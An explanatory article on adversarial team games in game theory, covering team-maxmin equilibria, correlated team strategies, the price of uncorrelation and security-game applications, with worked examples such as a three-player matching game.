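# Adversarial team games: how teams with a common payoff play against an opponent

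## What is an adversarial team game?

An adversarial team game is a game in which several players who share one payoff face an opponent whose payoff is the exact opposite of theirs. Teammates agree on which outcomes are good, but coordinating is difficult because each makes separate decisions, often with separate information, and may have no way to tell the others what they have seen or what they are about to do. Game theorists study how much such a team can guarantee itself against an opponent who plays as well as possible, and how hard it is to compute the strategy that guarantees it.

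Card games provide familiar examples of adversarial team games. In bridge, the two defenders play against the declarer and may not communicate privately, and in poker, two players can collude against a third. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) uses both examples. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) gives a security example, in which several agencies guard the same site but organisational rules keep them from sharing information.

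### Who plays, and for what

In the simplest version, each player chooses one action, and all players choose at the same time. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) numbers the players from 1 to n. Each player has a finite list of actions and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Players 1 to n−1 form the team because they all have the same payoff function, U_T. Player n is the adversary, with payoff function −U_T.

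*The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) defines a team as a set of players who receive identical payoffs in every outcome. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of the word. Two poker players who collude but each care only about their own chips would not be a team under this definition.

Researchers call these games zero-sum, somewhat loosely. If two teammates each receive 1 and the adversary receives −1, the payoffs add up to 1. Celli and Gatti make the sum zero by multiplying the adversary's loss by the number of teammates. This makes no substantive difference, because multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant never changes which strategy that player prefers.

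The other side can be a team too. In a two-team zero-sum game, the players fall into two groups. In each outcome, every member of one group receives the same payoff, and every member of the other receives its negative. Schulman and Vazirani's examples are competing firms and a model from evolutionary biology in which a species is the team, its genes are the players, and the variants of a gene are that player's actions. The model treats the frequencies of variants as independent from one gene to the next, so the teammates cannot coordinate. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, list machine learning among the applications, such as several classifiers facing several attackers.

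The terminology is not settled. Anagnostides and colleagues reserve "adversarial team game" for a team against one adversary and call the general case a team zero-sum game. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "adversarial team game" for both. Without qualification, the term most often means a game with one adversary.

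Authors also differ on whether an inability to coordinate belongs in the definition. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, define a team as players who share an objective but cannot coordinate their actions. Farina and colleagues let teammates plan together as much as they like before play and forbid only communication during it. It is easier to define the sides by their payoffs and to treat the rules about shared randomness and messages separately, as limits on which strategies the team can use. A game with the same payoffs can have very different values for the team under different rules.

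### The two-player case

Most of the vocabulary comes from games with one player on each side, where the theory is close to complete. Suppose two players each pick heads or tails. The row player wins 2 from the column player if both pick heads, 1 if both pick tails, and nothing if they differ. A payoff table records this, with one row for each action of the row player and one column for each action of the column player:

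| | Column player: heads | Column player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: heads** | 2 | 0 |
| **Row player: tails** | 0 | 1 |

Any fixed choice by the row player earns nothing against an opponent who predicts it, so the row player does better to randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets out the convention that the opponent may know the probabilities but not the action drawn from them. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent strategy.

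Suppose the row player picks heads with probability p. The average payoff is then 2p if the column player picks heads and 1−p if the column player picks tails. A best-responding column player chooses whichever is smaller. The row player's *maxmin value* is the largest average payoff the row player can guarantee against such an opponent. Here it is 2/3, reached at p = 1/3, where the two payoffs are equal. Any other p makes one of them lower.

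The column player can run the same reasoning from the other side. If the column player picks heads with probability q, the row player can earn 2q from heads or 1−q from tails and will take the larger. The column player keeps that larger amount as small as possible by choosing q = 1/3, and the result is again 2/3. This is the *minmax value*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers agree for every payoff table. If A is the table, y the row player's mixed strategy and x the column player's, the minimax theorem reads

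$$\max_{y}\min_{x}\; y^{\top}Ax \;=\; \min_{x}\max_{y}\; y^{\top}Ax .$$

The common number is the value of the game. A player who has to reveal a mixed strategy first loses nothing by doing so.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of a maxmin strategy and a minmax strategy, so every equilibrium gives the row player the same average payoff. Playing your part of any equilibrium is therefore sound, whichever equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

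Finding the strategies is a job for *linear programming*, a method for maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the example the row player looks for probabilities p_H and p_T, together with a number u that is as large as possible, such that

- 2p_H ≥ u, so that the guarantee holds if the column player picks heads;
- p_T ≥ u, so that it holds if the column player picks tails;
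- p_H + p_T = 1, with neither probability negative.

A larger table only adds more variables and constraints of the same kind. The column player's problem is also a linear program, and the two programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal when both have feasible solutions. The minimax theorem follows from this, as von Stengel shows. Because both problems are linear programs, a computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

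In October 1947, while developing linear programming, George Dantzig explained his ideas to von Neumann, who responded with an impromptu lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. Von Stengel points out that Dantzig's classic argument from the minimax theorem to duality has a gap, which later authors closed. Game theory needs the other direction, from duality to the minimax theorem, and that argument is easy and sound.

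### Between two players and many

When a third player with their own interests joins the game, different Nash equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, and no linear program selects one of them. Computing even one equilibrium is hard in general.

A team game has many players but only two interests. Schulman and Vazirani (2017) call the class "a natural bridge" between two-player zero-sum games and general multiplayer games, and Farina and colleagues call it "a popular middle ground". The better the team can coordinate, the more the game resembles a two-player one. If coordination is perfect, Schulman and Vazirani observe, each team is a single "virtual" player whose actions are the joint choices of its members. The theory of two-player zero-sum games then applies unchanged, though the payoff table may be enormous. With ten teammates and two actions each, the virtual player has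 1,024 actions.

If the teammates randomise independently, the chance that two of them pick a particular pair of actions is the product of their probabilities. Products are not linear, so the linear program above no longer applies, and neither does the minimax theorem. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that the value when the maximising side commits first is still never above the value when it commits last, but the two can differ, so it can matter which side commits first.

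Anagnostides and colleagues note that team zero-sum games also generalise potential games, in which one common function gives every player's gain from a change of action. A team zero-sum game is a potential game when the opponent has no choices to make, and an ordinary two-player zero-sum game when each team has one member.

### The matching game

A very small example illustrates most of the phenomena in adversarial team games. Two teammates and an adversary each pick heads or tails. The team scores 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's payoff is the negative of the team's score.

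| Teammates' choices | Adversary: heads | Adversary: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 | 0 |
| Both tails | 0 | 1 |
| One heads, one tails | 0 | 0 |

Basilico and colleagues analyse this game and a larger family of games with more teammates and more actions. The team's average score can take any of four values, even though the payoffs in the table stay the same.

Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails, and the team wins 1 from the adversary if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. If both teammates choose tails and the adversary chooses heads, the team gets 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither teammate can produce a match by switching alone and the adversary has no reason to switch. It is also a Nash equilibrium for all three to flip private fair coins, which gives the team 1/4 on average, the most it can guarantee when teammates randomise independently.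 Two equilibria of the same game can therefore give the team different payoffs, which never happens in a zero-sum game with one player on each side.

The score rises to **1/2** if the teammates flip a single coin out of the adversary's sight and both do what it shows. To reach **1**, the team needs a third member who sees the adversary's move and can report it before the others choose. Celli and Gatti call this player a spy, because the player has no real choices to make and contributes only by observing and reporting.

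### Games played in steps

A payoff table can't represent a spy, because it leaves out who moves when and who sees what. Game theorists include these details by using the *extensive form*, which lays a game out as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each position before the end belongs to one player, and the branches leaving it are that player's possible actions. Each end point, or leaf, gives a payoff for every player. Some positions belong to chance, an imaginary player who follows fixed and publicly known probabilities, as in the deal of a card game.

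*Information sets* represent what players know. Each one is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every position in the group, since otherwise the player could use them to rule out some of the positions. In poker, deals that differ only in the opponents' hidden cards share an information set. In chess, where nothing is hidden, every information set contains a single position.

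The matching game can be written in this form. The adversary moves at the root. The first teammate then has two possible positions, one after heads and one after tails, which form one information set because the teammate cannot see the adversary's move. The second teammate has four positions, also in one information set. The tree ends in eight leaves, two of which pay the team 1. The game would be the same if all three players moved at once, since none of them sees another's move before choosing.

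The spy moves directly after the adversary and sees what the adversary did, so each of the spy's two positions is a separate information set. Each has only one action. If the spy cannot send a message, nothing changes for the rest of the team, and the best the team can do is still 1/2.

A player's plan in such a game fixes an action at every information set that player might reach, and a joint plan does so for every teammate. A player with 30 information sets and two actions at each has up to about a billion plans, so a table with one row per plan soon becomes too large to use, even for two players.

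The two-player case avoids this difficulty by assuming *perfect recall*, which means that no player forgets anything they have seen or done. Formally, at all positions in one information set, the player to move has passed through the same earlier information sets and taken the same actions there. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same effect by randomly drawing a complete plan before play starts or by drawing an action afresh at each information set.

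Kuhn's result allows a much smaller description of a strategy, the *sequence form*, which Romanovskii found in 1962 and von Stengel later rediscovered. For each sequence of a player's own actions, it records the probability that the player takes all of them. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each information set the probability of arriving there is split among the available actions. These conditions are linear, and there are only about as many of them as the player has information sets, so linear programming works again, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Farina and colleagues cite superhuman programs for two-player Texas hold'em as a sign of how well researchers understand this case.

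Each member of a team can have perfect recall while the team as a whole does not. A bridge defender remembers every card they have held and played, but has never seen their partner's hand. To follow the rules, a coordinator making all the decisions for both defenders would have to know one hand when choosing for one defender and forget it when choosing for the other. Carminati and colleagues formalize this by showing that a team game is equivalent to a two-player game in which players forget. Much of the difficulty of team games arises because Kuhn's equivalence does not hold in general for such a player, and the sequence form no longer describes everything the player can do.

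### Where the subject came from

The word "team" in this sense goes back to economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific account of organisations that drew on the theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the then-new theory of communication. He judged the task too big to take on at once, so he began with the team, a particularly simple form of organisation. His theory was about people who have a common goal but different information, and it did not include an opponent.

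von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, supplied one. They set a team against a single adversary in games where everyone moves once, and asked for the independent strategies that maximise the team's guaranteed payoff. Their main result was that such strategies, together with a suitable reply by the adversary, always form a Nash equilibrium. Around the same time, other mathematicians were studying rendezvous-evasion games, in which two players try to find each other before a searcher finds them, but computer scientists took little interest for years. When Basilico and colleagues surveyed the field in 2016, they knew of only two computational works on the team-maxmin equilibrium.

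Celli and Gatti then extended the idea to games played in steps, in what they describe as the first computational study of such team games. In a game with a single simultaneous move, coordination depends only on whether the teammates can share a random draw before they act. In a game with several moves, teammates may also learn things during play that would be useful to their partners. Celli and Gatti therefore distinguish teams that can talk before and during play, teams that can talk only beforehand, and teams that cannot talk at all, and they define a separate equilibrium concept for each.

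## What can a team guarantee when its members randomise independently?

Basilico and colleagues describe teammates who can decide their strategies jointly but cannot synchronise their actions. Before play, one may agree to pick heads with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.8, but they cannot link their draws to make sure they pick heads on the same occasions.

Write x_i for the strategy of teammate i, y for the adversary's strategy and U for the team's payoff. The most that this team can guarantee itself is

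$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}}\;\min_{y}\;U(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1},y).$$

The inner minimum is the team's average payoff against an adversary who knows every teammate's probabilities and replies as harmfully as possible. The outer maximum is taken over all independent strategies. Strategies that reach this maximum form a *team-maxmin profile*, and the payoff they guarantee is the *team-maxmin value*. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* (TME) is a team-maxmin profile together with an adversary strategy such that no player, including the adversary, gains by switching alone.

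A team-maxmin profile always exists, because the guarantee varies continuously with the probabilities and the probabilities range over a closed and bounded set. Von Stengel and Koller proved the much less obvious result that the adversary always has a reply that forms an equilibrium with this profile.

### The value of the matching game

In the matching game, where the team scores 1 if all three players make the same choice, let the teammates pick heads with probabilities p and q. If the adversary picks heads, the team scores pq on average. If the adversary picks tails, it scores (1−p)(1−q). A mixture of the two gives something in between, so the adversary does the most harm with whichever action leaves the team less, and the team has to solve

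$$\max_{0\le p,q\le 1}\;\min\{\,pq,\;(1-p)(1-q)\,\}.$$

Farina (2021) solves this with a symmetry argument in the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*. Swapping the names of heads and tails turns p and q into 1−p and 1−q without changing the guarantee, so we can assume that p+q is at most 1. The smaller of the two scores is then pq, because (1−p)(1−q) equals pq + (1−p−q). For any p, the best choice is q = 1−p, which gives p(1−p). This is largest at p = 1/2, so both teammates should flip a fair coin, and the team-maxmin value is 1/4.

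The problem is non-convex as well as non-linear because the team's variables are multiplied together. In a convex maximisation problem, the point halfway between two solutions is allowed and does at least as well as their average, so a search that keeps making small improvements ends at the best solution overall. The matching game does not have this property. If both teammates always pick heads, they guarantee 0, and if both flip fair coins, they guarantee 1/4. Halfway between, both pick heads with probability 3/4, and the guarantee is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is less than the average of 1/8. Small changes from "always heads" also improve the guarantee very little. If each teammate moves a probability ε to tails, it rises only to ε².

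### Why the best guarantee is a Nash equilibrium

The easy part of the theorem is that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than the team-maxmin value. In any Nash equilibrium the adversary plays a best response, so the team gets only what its strategies guarantee against any reply. By definition, no independent strategies guarantee more than the team-maxmin value. So if an equilibrium gives the team exactly that value, the team's strategies in it form a team-maxmin profile.

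It is harder to prove that every team-maxmin profile belongs to some Nash equilibrium, because the adversary must stop every teammate from deviating with a single mixed strategy. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) splits the game into two-player games, one for each teammate, in which that teammate plays the adversary while the other teammates' strategies stay fixed. The ordinary minimax theorem gives the adversary a good strategy in each of these games, but these strategies could all be different. Iimura's theorem provides one strategy that works in all of the games at once.

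The argument is easiest to follow with two teammates. Let s₁ and s₂ be a team-maxmin profile with value v. Take any alternative strategies x₁ and x₂, and add up what the team would get if only the first teammate switched and what it would get if only the second did:

$$S(x_1,x_2,y)=U(x_1,s_2,y)+U(s_1,x_2,y).$$

Each term of S varies one teammate's strategy and holds the other's fixed, so S never multiplies x₁ by x₂. S is therefore the payoff of an ordinary two-player zero-sum game in which an imaginary player picks both x₁ and x₂ and the adversary picks y. If the imaginary player picks x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂, S is at least 2v.

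Could the imaginary player guarantee more than 2v? Suppose some x₁ and x₂ made S at least 2v+δ against every y, for some positive δ. In the real game, let each teammate use the new strategy with a small probability ε and the old one otherwise. Both use the old strategies with probability (1−ε)², only the first uses a new one with probability ε(1−ε), only the second does so with the same probability, and both do with probability ε². Against any y, the team then receives at least

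$$(1-\varepsilon^2)\,v+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta+\varepsilon^2 u,$$

where u is the payoff when both have switched. The gain from δ is proportional to ε, and any loss from u is proportional to ε². For small enough ε the gain is larger, so the team would have guaranteed more than v, which is impossible. The value of the two-player game is therefore exactly 2v.

Linear-programming duality now supplies a mixture for the adversary, call it y₀, that holds S to at most 2v whatever x₁ and x₂ are. Two substitutions finish the proof:

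- Put s₁ and s₂ into S. The team gets at most v against y₀, and since its profile guarantees v, it gets exactly v. The adversary cannot push the team any lower, so y₀ is a best response.
- Put s₂ into S and leave x₁ free. The second term is v, so the first is at most v, and the first teammate gains nothing by switching. The same holds for the second teammate.

S gains one term for each additional teammate. As Iimura notes, von Stengel and Koller prove that an equilibrium exists without using Nash's existence theorem or any other fixed-point theorem.

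The adversary can also find y₀ in practice by solving a linear program, which *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* sets out. For two teammates, the program chooses the mixture y and two numbers z₁ and z₂ so as to

- minimise z₁ + z₂,
- with z₁ at least as large as what the first teammate could earn from each action against s₂ and y,
- and z₂ at least as large as what the second could earn from each action against s₁ and y.

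When both teammates flip fair coins in the matching game and the adversary picks heads with probability q, each teammate earns q/2 on average from heads and (1 − q)/2 from tails. The program minimises the larger of these payoffs, so the adversary flips a fair coin too. Each teammate then gets 1/4 from either action, and no one can gain by switching alone.

This mixture is the only one that gives neither teammate a reason to deviate. When both teammates flip fair coins, the team gets 1/4 whatever the adversary does, so every adversary strategy is a best response. But if the adversary always picked tails, for example, either teammate could raise the team's score to 1/2 by always picking tails too.

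### Equilibria that pay the team nothing

In the matching game's equilibrium worth 0, both teammates pick the same side, such as heads, and the adversary picks the other. No player gains by switching alone, so the team can improve its payoff only if both teammates switch together. It is never an equilibrium for one teammate to always pick heads and the other to always pick tails, because whatever the adversary does, at least one of them could sometimes make all three choices match by switching.

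Basilico and colleagues measure the loss with the *price of anarchy*, defined here as the team-maxmin value divided by the team's payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the matching game these are 1/4 and 0, so the ratio can be infinite even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1. They interpret the ratio as the loss to players who share a goal but don't choose their strategies together as a team.

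An infinite ratio can reflect a small loss, since any positive value divided by zero is infinite. The absolute loss in the matching game is 1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can be much larger in other games. Suppose the team scores 1 if both teammates pick heads and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's choice makes no difference. Both picking tails is a Nash equilibrium worth 0, while the team-maxmin value is 1. This loss arises entirely because each teammate takes the other's choice as given.

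The *Algorithms and Complexity* paper also helps to explain where the bad equilibria come from. The proof above requires only that no small change to s₁ and s₂ improves the guarantee at a rate proportional to ε, so it also applies to strategies that are not the best overall. "Always heads" is one example, because the improvement there is only ε². The same linear program then returns "always tails" as the adversary's reply, giving the equilibrium worth 0.

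### What a unique value settles

In a general game with three or more players, a player who wants to play well must first work out which equilibrium the others have in mind. This is the equilibrium selection problem. The TME avoids most of it, because the maximum value is unique and every TME gives the team that value. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) defines the TME as the Nash equilibrium that maximises the team's payoff, which is equivalent by the theorem above.

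Basilico and colleagues also describe the equilibrium itself as unique "except for degeneracies". They see this as useful in security, because a defender who knows the equilibrium can forecast what the attacker will do.

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can safely play their part of any equilibrium, but a team can score less if teammates follow different team-maxmin profiles. Suppose the team scores 1 when the two teammates match and 0 otherwise, whatever the adversary does. Both picking heads is a team-maxmin profile, and so is both picking tails, but if each teammate follows a different one, the team scores 0. A small bonus for matching on heads would break the tie, so the example could fairly be called degenerate. Still, symmetric games are common enough that teammates should agree on a profile, not only on the value.

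Teammates who can meet to agree on probabilities could presumably also agree on a secret random draw, so the TME fits best where something prevents that. If they can share a draw, the team can usually do better, and the *price of uncorrelation* measures by how much.

### Irrational probabilities

A two-player zero-sum game with rational payoffs always has optimal strategies with rational probabilities. The TME can require irrational probabilities, even in tiny games. Suppose the matching game now pays the team 2 when all three players pick tails. The team then maximises the smaller of pq and 2(1−p)(1−q). At the optimum the two are equal and p = q, so p² = 2(1−p)². This gives p = 2−√2 ≈ 0.586 and a value of 6−4√2 ≈ 0.343.

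The example comes from *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008), which studies the same problem from the adversary's side. In that version, the single player receives the positive payoffs and the other two try to keep that player's payoff low. Basilico and colleagues noticed that the two could then hold the single player to 0 by mismatching. Changing the sign of the payoffs repairs the example.

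Hansen and colleagues also determined when irrational values can occur with two teammates. Either the adversary must have two actions and the game at least three different payoffs, or the adversary must have at least three actions and the game two different payoffs. Their example of the second case amounts to a guessing game. Each teammate chooses to be in or out, and the adversary makes one of three guesses: the first teammate is out, the second is out, or both are in. The adversary scores 1 for a correct guess. If each teammate is in with probability p, the guesses are correct with probabilities 1−p, 1−p and p². The teammates do best when these are equal, so p = (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618. The adversary then guesses correctly about 38% of the time.

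When the adversary has two actions and there are only two possible payoffs, the value is always rational. If the payoffs are 0 and 1, Hansen and colleagues show by case analysis that the value for a team of two must be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1, however many actions the teammates have.

Irrational probabilities and values matter very little to someone who has to play the game. If both teammates in the first example round their probability to 0.586, they guarantee 0.3428 instead of 0.3431. Irrationality matters more for theory, because a computer may be unable to print an exact solution as a fraction or a finite decimal. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the exact problem, deciding whether the single player's value in a three-player game is at most 0, among those as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

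### Joint deviations

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player switching alone. Carminati and colleagues point out that two teammates may still gain by switching together, in a TME as well as in the bad equilibria. Suppose all three players in the matching game flip fair coins, so that the team scores 1/4. If both teammates switch to heads, they always match each other and match the adversary half the time, so the score doubles to 1/2.

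In the matching game, the team can guarantee 1/4, because two fair coins earn that much whatever the adversary does. The adversary can't guarantee holding the team to 1/4, since their equilibrium mixture does so only as long as the teammates don't change their strategies together. If the teammates can, the best the adversary can do is hold them to 1/2, as Farina shows, and the mixture that does so is again the fair coin. In a two-player zero-sum game these two numbers would be equal. Here, an adversary who knows the teammates' probabilities can hold them to 1/4, while teammates who know the adversary's mixture and can choose together get at least 1/2.

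Farina suggests using the word "equilibrium" carefully for the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME). Carminati and colleagues define the TME by the team's strategies alone and observe that these strategies are not in equilibrium if one player controls the whole team, because that player could change several teammates' actions at once. They keep the name because von Stengel and Koller proved that, when teammates decide separately and face a single adversary, the TMEs are exactly the Nash equilibria with the highest team payoff. This can fail when the other side is also a team.

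### Games with infinitely many choices

Players in a finite game pick from a list, but many economic choices, such as a price or a quantity, can vary continuously. Iimura gives two versions of the theorem that extend it to games with continuous choices, and suggests industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete, as one application.

In the first version, every player makes a definite choice from a compact convex set, such as an interval that includes its end points. A TME exists if the team's payoff is bounded, meets mild continuity conditions, and is concave in each teammate's own choice and convex in the adversary's. Concave means that the average of two choices pays at least the average of their payoffs, and convex means that it pays at most that. The payoff need not be concave in the teammates' choices together, so the product of two teammates' efforts is allowed.

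The second version drops the concavity and convexity assumptions and lets the players randomise over compact sets of choices. The expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, so the first version applies when the distributions are treated as the players' choices. Finite games are a special case.

The proof follows the same steps as the one for finite games, with Sion's minimax theorem, a 1958 generalisation of von Neumann's, replacing linear-programming duality. Concavity turns the equation for small changes into an inequality in the direction the proof needs. Sion's theorem needs only quasiconcavity, a weaker condition that requires the set of choices with at least a given payoff to have no gaps. Under that condition the adversary still has a good strategy against each teammate separately. Whether one strategy must work against all of them is an open question, because the argument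 about small changes depends on concavity.

### Threats in repeated games

The team-maxmin value also appears in games without any team. In a repeated game, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) describes the standard construction. The players agree on a schedule of play, and if one of them departs from it, all the others switch to strategies that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. These minimum payoffs, one for each player, make up the game's *threat point*. The simplest folk theorem states that players can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them at least their threat-point payoff.

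During the punishment, the other players act as a team whose payoff is the negative of the punished player's, even if they had nothing in common before. If they randomise independently, the harshest punishment is a team-maxmin profile, and the punished player's payoff is minus the team-maxmin value. The threat point is therefore as hard to compute as the value. Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard with three players.

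Repeating a game doesn't help punishers coordinate if everyone sees and remembers every move. They could use past moves as a shared source of randomness, but the punished player can infer whatever they infer, so from that player's point of view the punishers' next moves are still independent. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, examine this with the matching game, in which the punished player loses 1 whenever all three players match. Independent punishers impose an average loss of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for punishers who share a hidden coin.

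Limited memory changes this. Suppose each punisher can base a move only on the last k rounds. Peretz showed earlier that two punishers can then approximate a random but coordinated pattern that repeats every 2k rounds. A punished player who looked only at the punishers' moves and remembered fewer than 2k rounds would never recognise the repetition, and each round would look like a new flip of a shared coin. But the punished player can use their own moves to record what they have seen before they forget it. Bavly and Peretz proved that the amount of coordination the punishers can achieve is at most proportional to their memory divided by the punished player's memory. A player who remembers far more rounds than the punishers can therefore keep the average loss close to 1/4.

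## How much does a team lose by not coordinating?

Teammates who randomise independently can guarantee 1/4 in the matching game. The benchmark is what the same two players could guarantee if they shared a random draw hidden from the adversary.

A *correlated strategy* is a probability distribution over joint actions, where a joint action names one action for each teammate. The teammates draw one joint action in secret, and each plays their part of it. The adversary may know the distribution but not the draw. Write p(a) for the probability of joint action a, and U(a, b) for the team's payoff when the adversary plays b. The team then has to

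- make v as large as possible,
- with Σ p(a)U(a, b) ≥ v for every adversary action b, where the sum runs over all joint actions,
- and with probabilities that are never negative and add up to 1.

This is the linear program for a two-player game, with the team's joint actions in place of the row player's actions, so the minimax theorem holds. If n−1 teammates have m actions each, the team has m^(n−1) joint actions, but some optimal solution uses at most as many of them as the adversary has actions. In one-move games, the resulting equilibrium is the team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor), which is also defined for games played in steps.

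In the matching game, the best correlated strategy is for both teammates to follow the same coin flip, which the adversary cannot see. This guarantees the team 1/2, twice what independent teammates can guarantee. No strategy can guarantee more, because an adversary who flips a fair coin limits the team to 1/2.

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) note in *Dicey Games* that a shared random source doesn't help a team if the adversary can also see it. Once everyone has seen the result, the teammates can only randomise independently, and they would do at least as well by always playing as if the most favourable result had come up.

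### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues define the *price of uncorrelation* as the team's value with a correlated strategy divided by its value with independent strategies. It is 2 in the matching game. It is 1 in any game where some fixed joint action is optimal for the team even if the opponent knows it, because the team then gains nothing by randomizing together in secret.

The definition assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and the ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every payoff in the matching game and halving the result keeps the payoffs between 0 and 1 and gives no player a reason to act differently. But it changes the two values to 3/4 and 5/8, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.2. The ratio is easiest to interpret when the team's worst outcome has a payoff of 0.

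To see how large the loss can get, suppose all n players, including the adversary, choose among m actions, and the team scores 1 if all the choices match and 0 otherwise. With a shared random draw, the teammates can pick one of the m actions uniformly and all play it, which guarantees an expected score of 1/m. The adversary can keep them from doing better by also picking uniformly.

Without a shared draw, write s_i(a) for the probability that teammate i plays action a. The adversary picks the action on which the whole team is least likely to agree, so the guarantee is the smallest of m products, and

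$$\min_a \prod_i s_i(a)\;\le\;\prod_i\Big(\prod_a s_i(a)\Big)^{1/m}\;\le\;\frac{1}{m^{\,n-1}}.$$

The first step holds because the smallest of m numbers is at most their geometric mean, and the second because the geometric mean of one teammate's probabilities is at most their ordinary average, 1/m. Uniform play reaches the bound. Basilico and colleagues get the same value by symmetry, which isn't quite enough in a non-convex problem, but the inequality completes the proof.

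In this game, the price of uncorrelation is m^(n−2), the team's chance of winning with a hidden draw (1/m) divided by its chance with independent play (1/m^(n−1)). With four teammates (n = 5) and ten actions (m = 10), the team wins one game in ten with a hidden draw and one in 10,000 with independent play.

### Turning a correlated strategy into independent ones

The price of uncorrelation is at most m^(n−2) in any game, and Basilico and colleagues prove this with a procedure that a team could use. The procedure starts from an optimal correlated strategy p with value v. The first teammate plays each action with the same probability as in p. Every other teammate picks uniformly from the actions that p assigns to them with positive probability.

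For any joint action a that p uses, the first teammate plays their part with probability at least p(a), since other joint actions may contain the same part. Each of the n−2 others plays theirs with probability at least 1/m, since no list has more than m actions. So the team plays a with probability at least p(a)/m^(n−2). Payoffs are never negative, so any other joint actions the team plays cannot lower its expected payoff. The team's expected payoff is therefore at least v/m^(n−2) against every adversary action.

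Only one teammate keeps the original frequencies because the guarantee can fall much further if both do. Suppose the team's payoff in the three-player game is 0.01 for matching on tails and still 1 for matching on heads. A team with a shared draw picks heads about 1% of the time and guarantees about 0.0099. If both teammates kept those frequencies but drew separately, they would both pick heads about once in 10,000 games, and the guarantee would fall by a factor of about 100. If one keeps the frequencies and the other flips a fair coin, they guarantee half of 0.0099, which matches the bound.

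The procedure is optimal in the worst case, but not for every game. It gives a tighter bound when the lists are short, because the length of each list can replace m in the argument.

### Teammates who share only some of their coins

Real teams may fall between the two extremes. Brice and colleagues study teams in which each source of randomness is visible to only some teammates. Their main example is the matching game with three teammates, two actions and one adversary.

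| Who shares a hidden random source | Team's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/8 |
| One pair of teammates | 1/4 |
| Each pair has its own | about 0.278 |
| All three share one | 1/2 |

In the third row, each pair of teammates shares a random number between 0 and 1, so every teammate sees two of the three numbers. A teammate plays heads if both of their numbers are at least α, and tails otherwise. All three play heads when all three numbers are at least α, which has probability (1−α)³. All three play tails when at least two numbers are below α, because each teammate then sees at least one of them. This has probability 3α²−2α³. These probabilities both equal about 0.278 at α ≈ 0.347.

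Brice and colleagues prove that no other rule does better, which is much harder than finding the rule. Playing heads when the two numbers add up to at most 1 looks just as natural, but it is no better than letting a single pair share a number. Brice and colleagues also prove that in any such game, a team needs to divide the possible values of a shared number into no more ranges than the adversary has actions.

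All of these teams get a single try. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) shows that when a team can try repeatedly, teammates without shared randomness can sometimes win with probability as close to 1 as they like.

### Games in which the loss stays small

The matching game is harsh because every teammate has to choose correctly, whereas in many security problems one correct choice is enough. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, 2013) studies several defenders who protect a set of targets against one attacker. At the port of New York, for example, the US Coast Guard and several police departments schedule their boat patrols separately. The attacker knows how often each target is covered and attacks the best one.

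Their smallest example has three targets in a row. One defender can cover the left or the middle target, and the other can cover the middle or the right. With a shared random draw, the defenders leave each target open a third of the time, so any attack fails with probability 2/3. If they randomise independently, each covers their outer target with probability 0.618, and an attack fails with the same probability. This is equivalent to the guessing game of Hansen and colleagues, where "in" means that a defender covers the outer target. The ratio between the two probabilities of stopping an attack is only 1.078, although the general bound would allow 2.

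When all targets are equally valuable, Jiang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the team's payoff with coordination to its payoff without it never exceeds e/(e−1), or about 1.58, however many defenders there are. Defenders who randomize together never need to double up on a target, so the chance that a target is covered is the sum of each defender's chance of covering it. If they keep the same frequencies but randomize separately, they sometimes double up, but a target whose individual chances add up to c is still covered with probability at least 1−e^(−c). Since c is at most 1, that is at least 63% of c.

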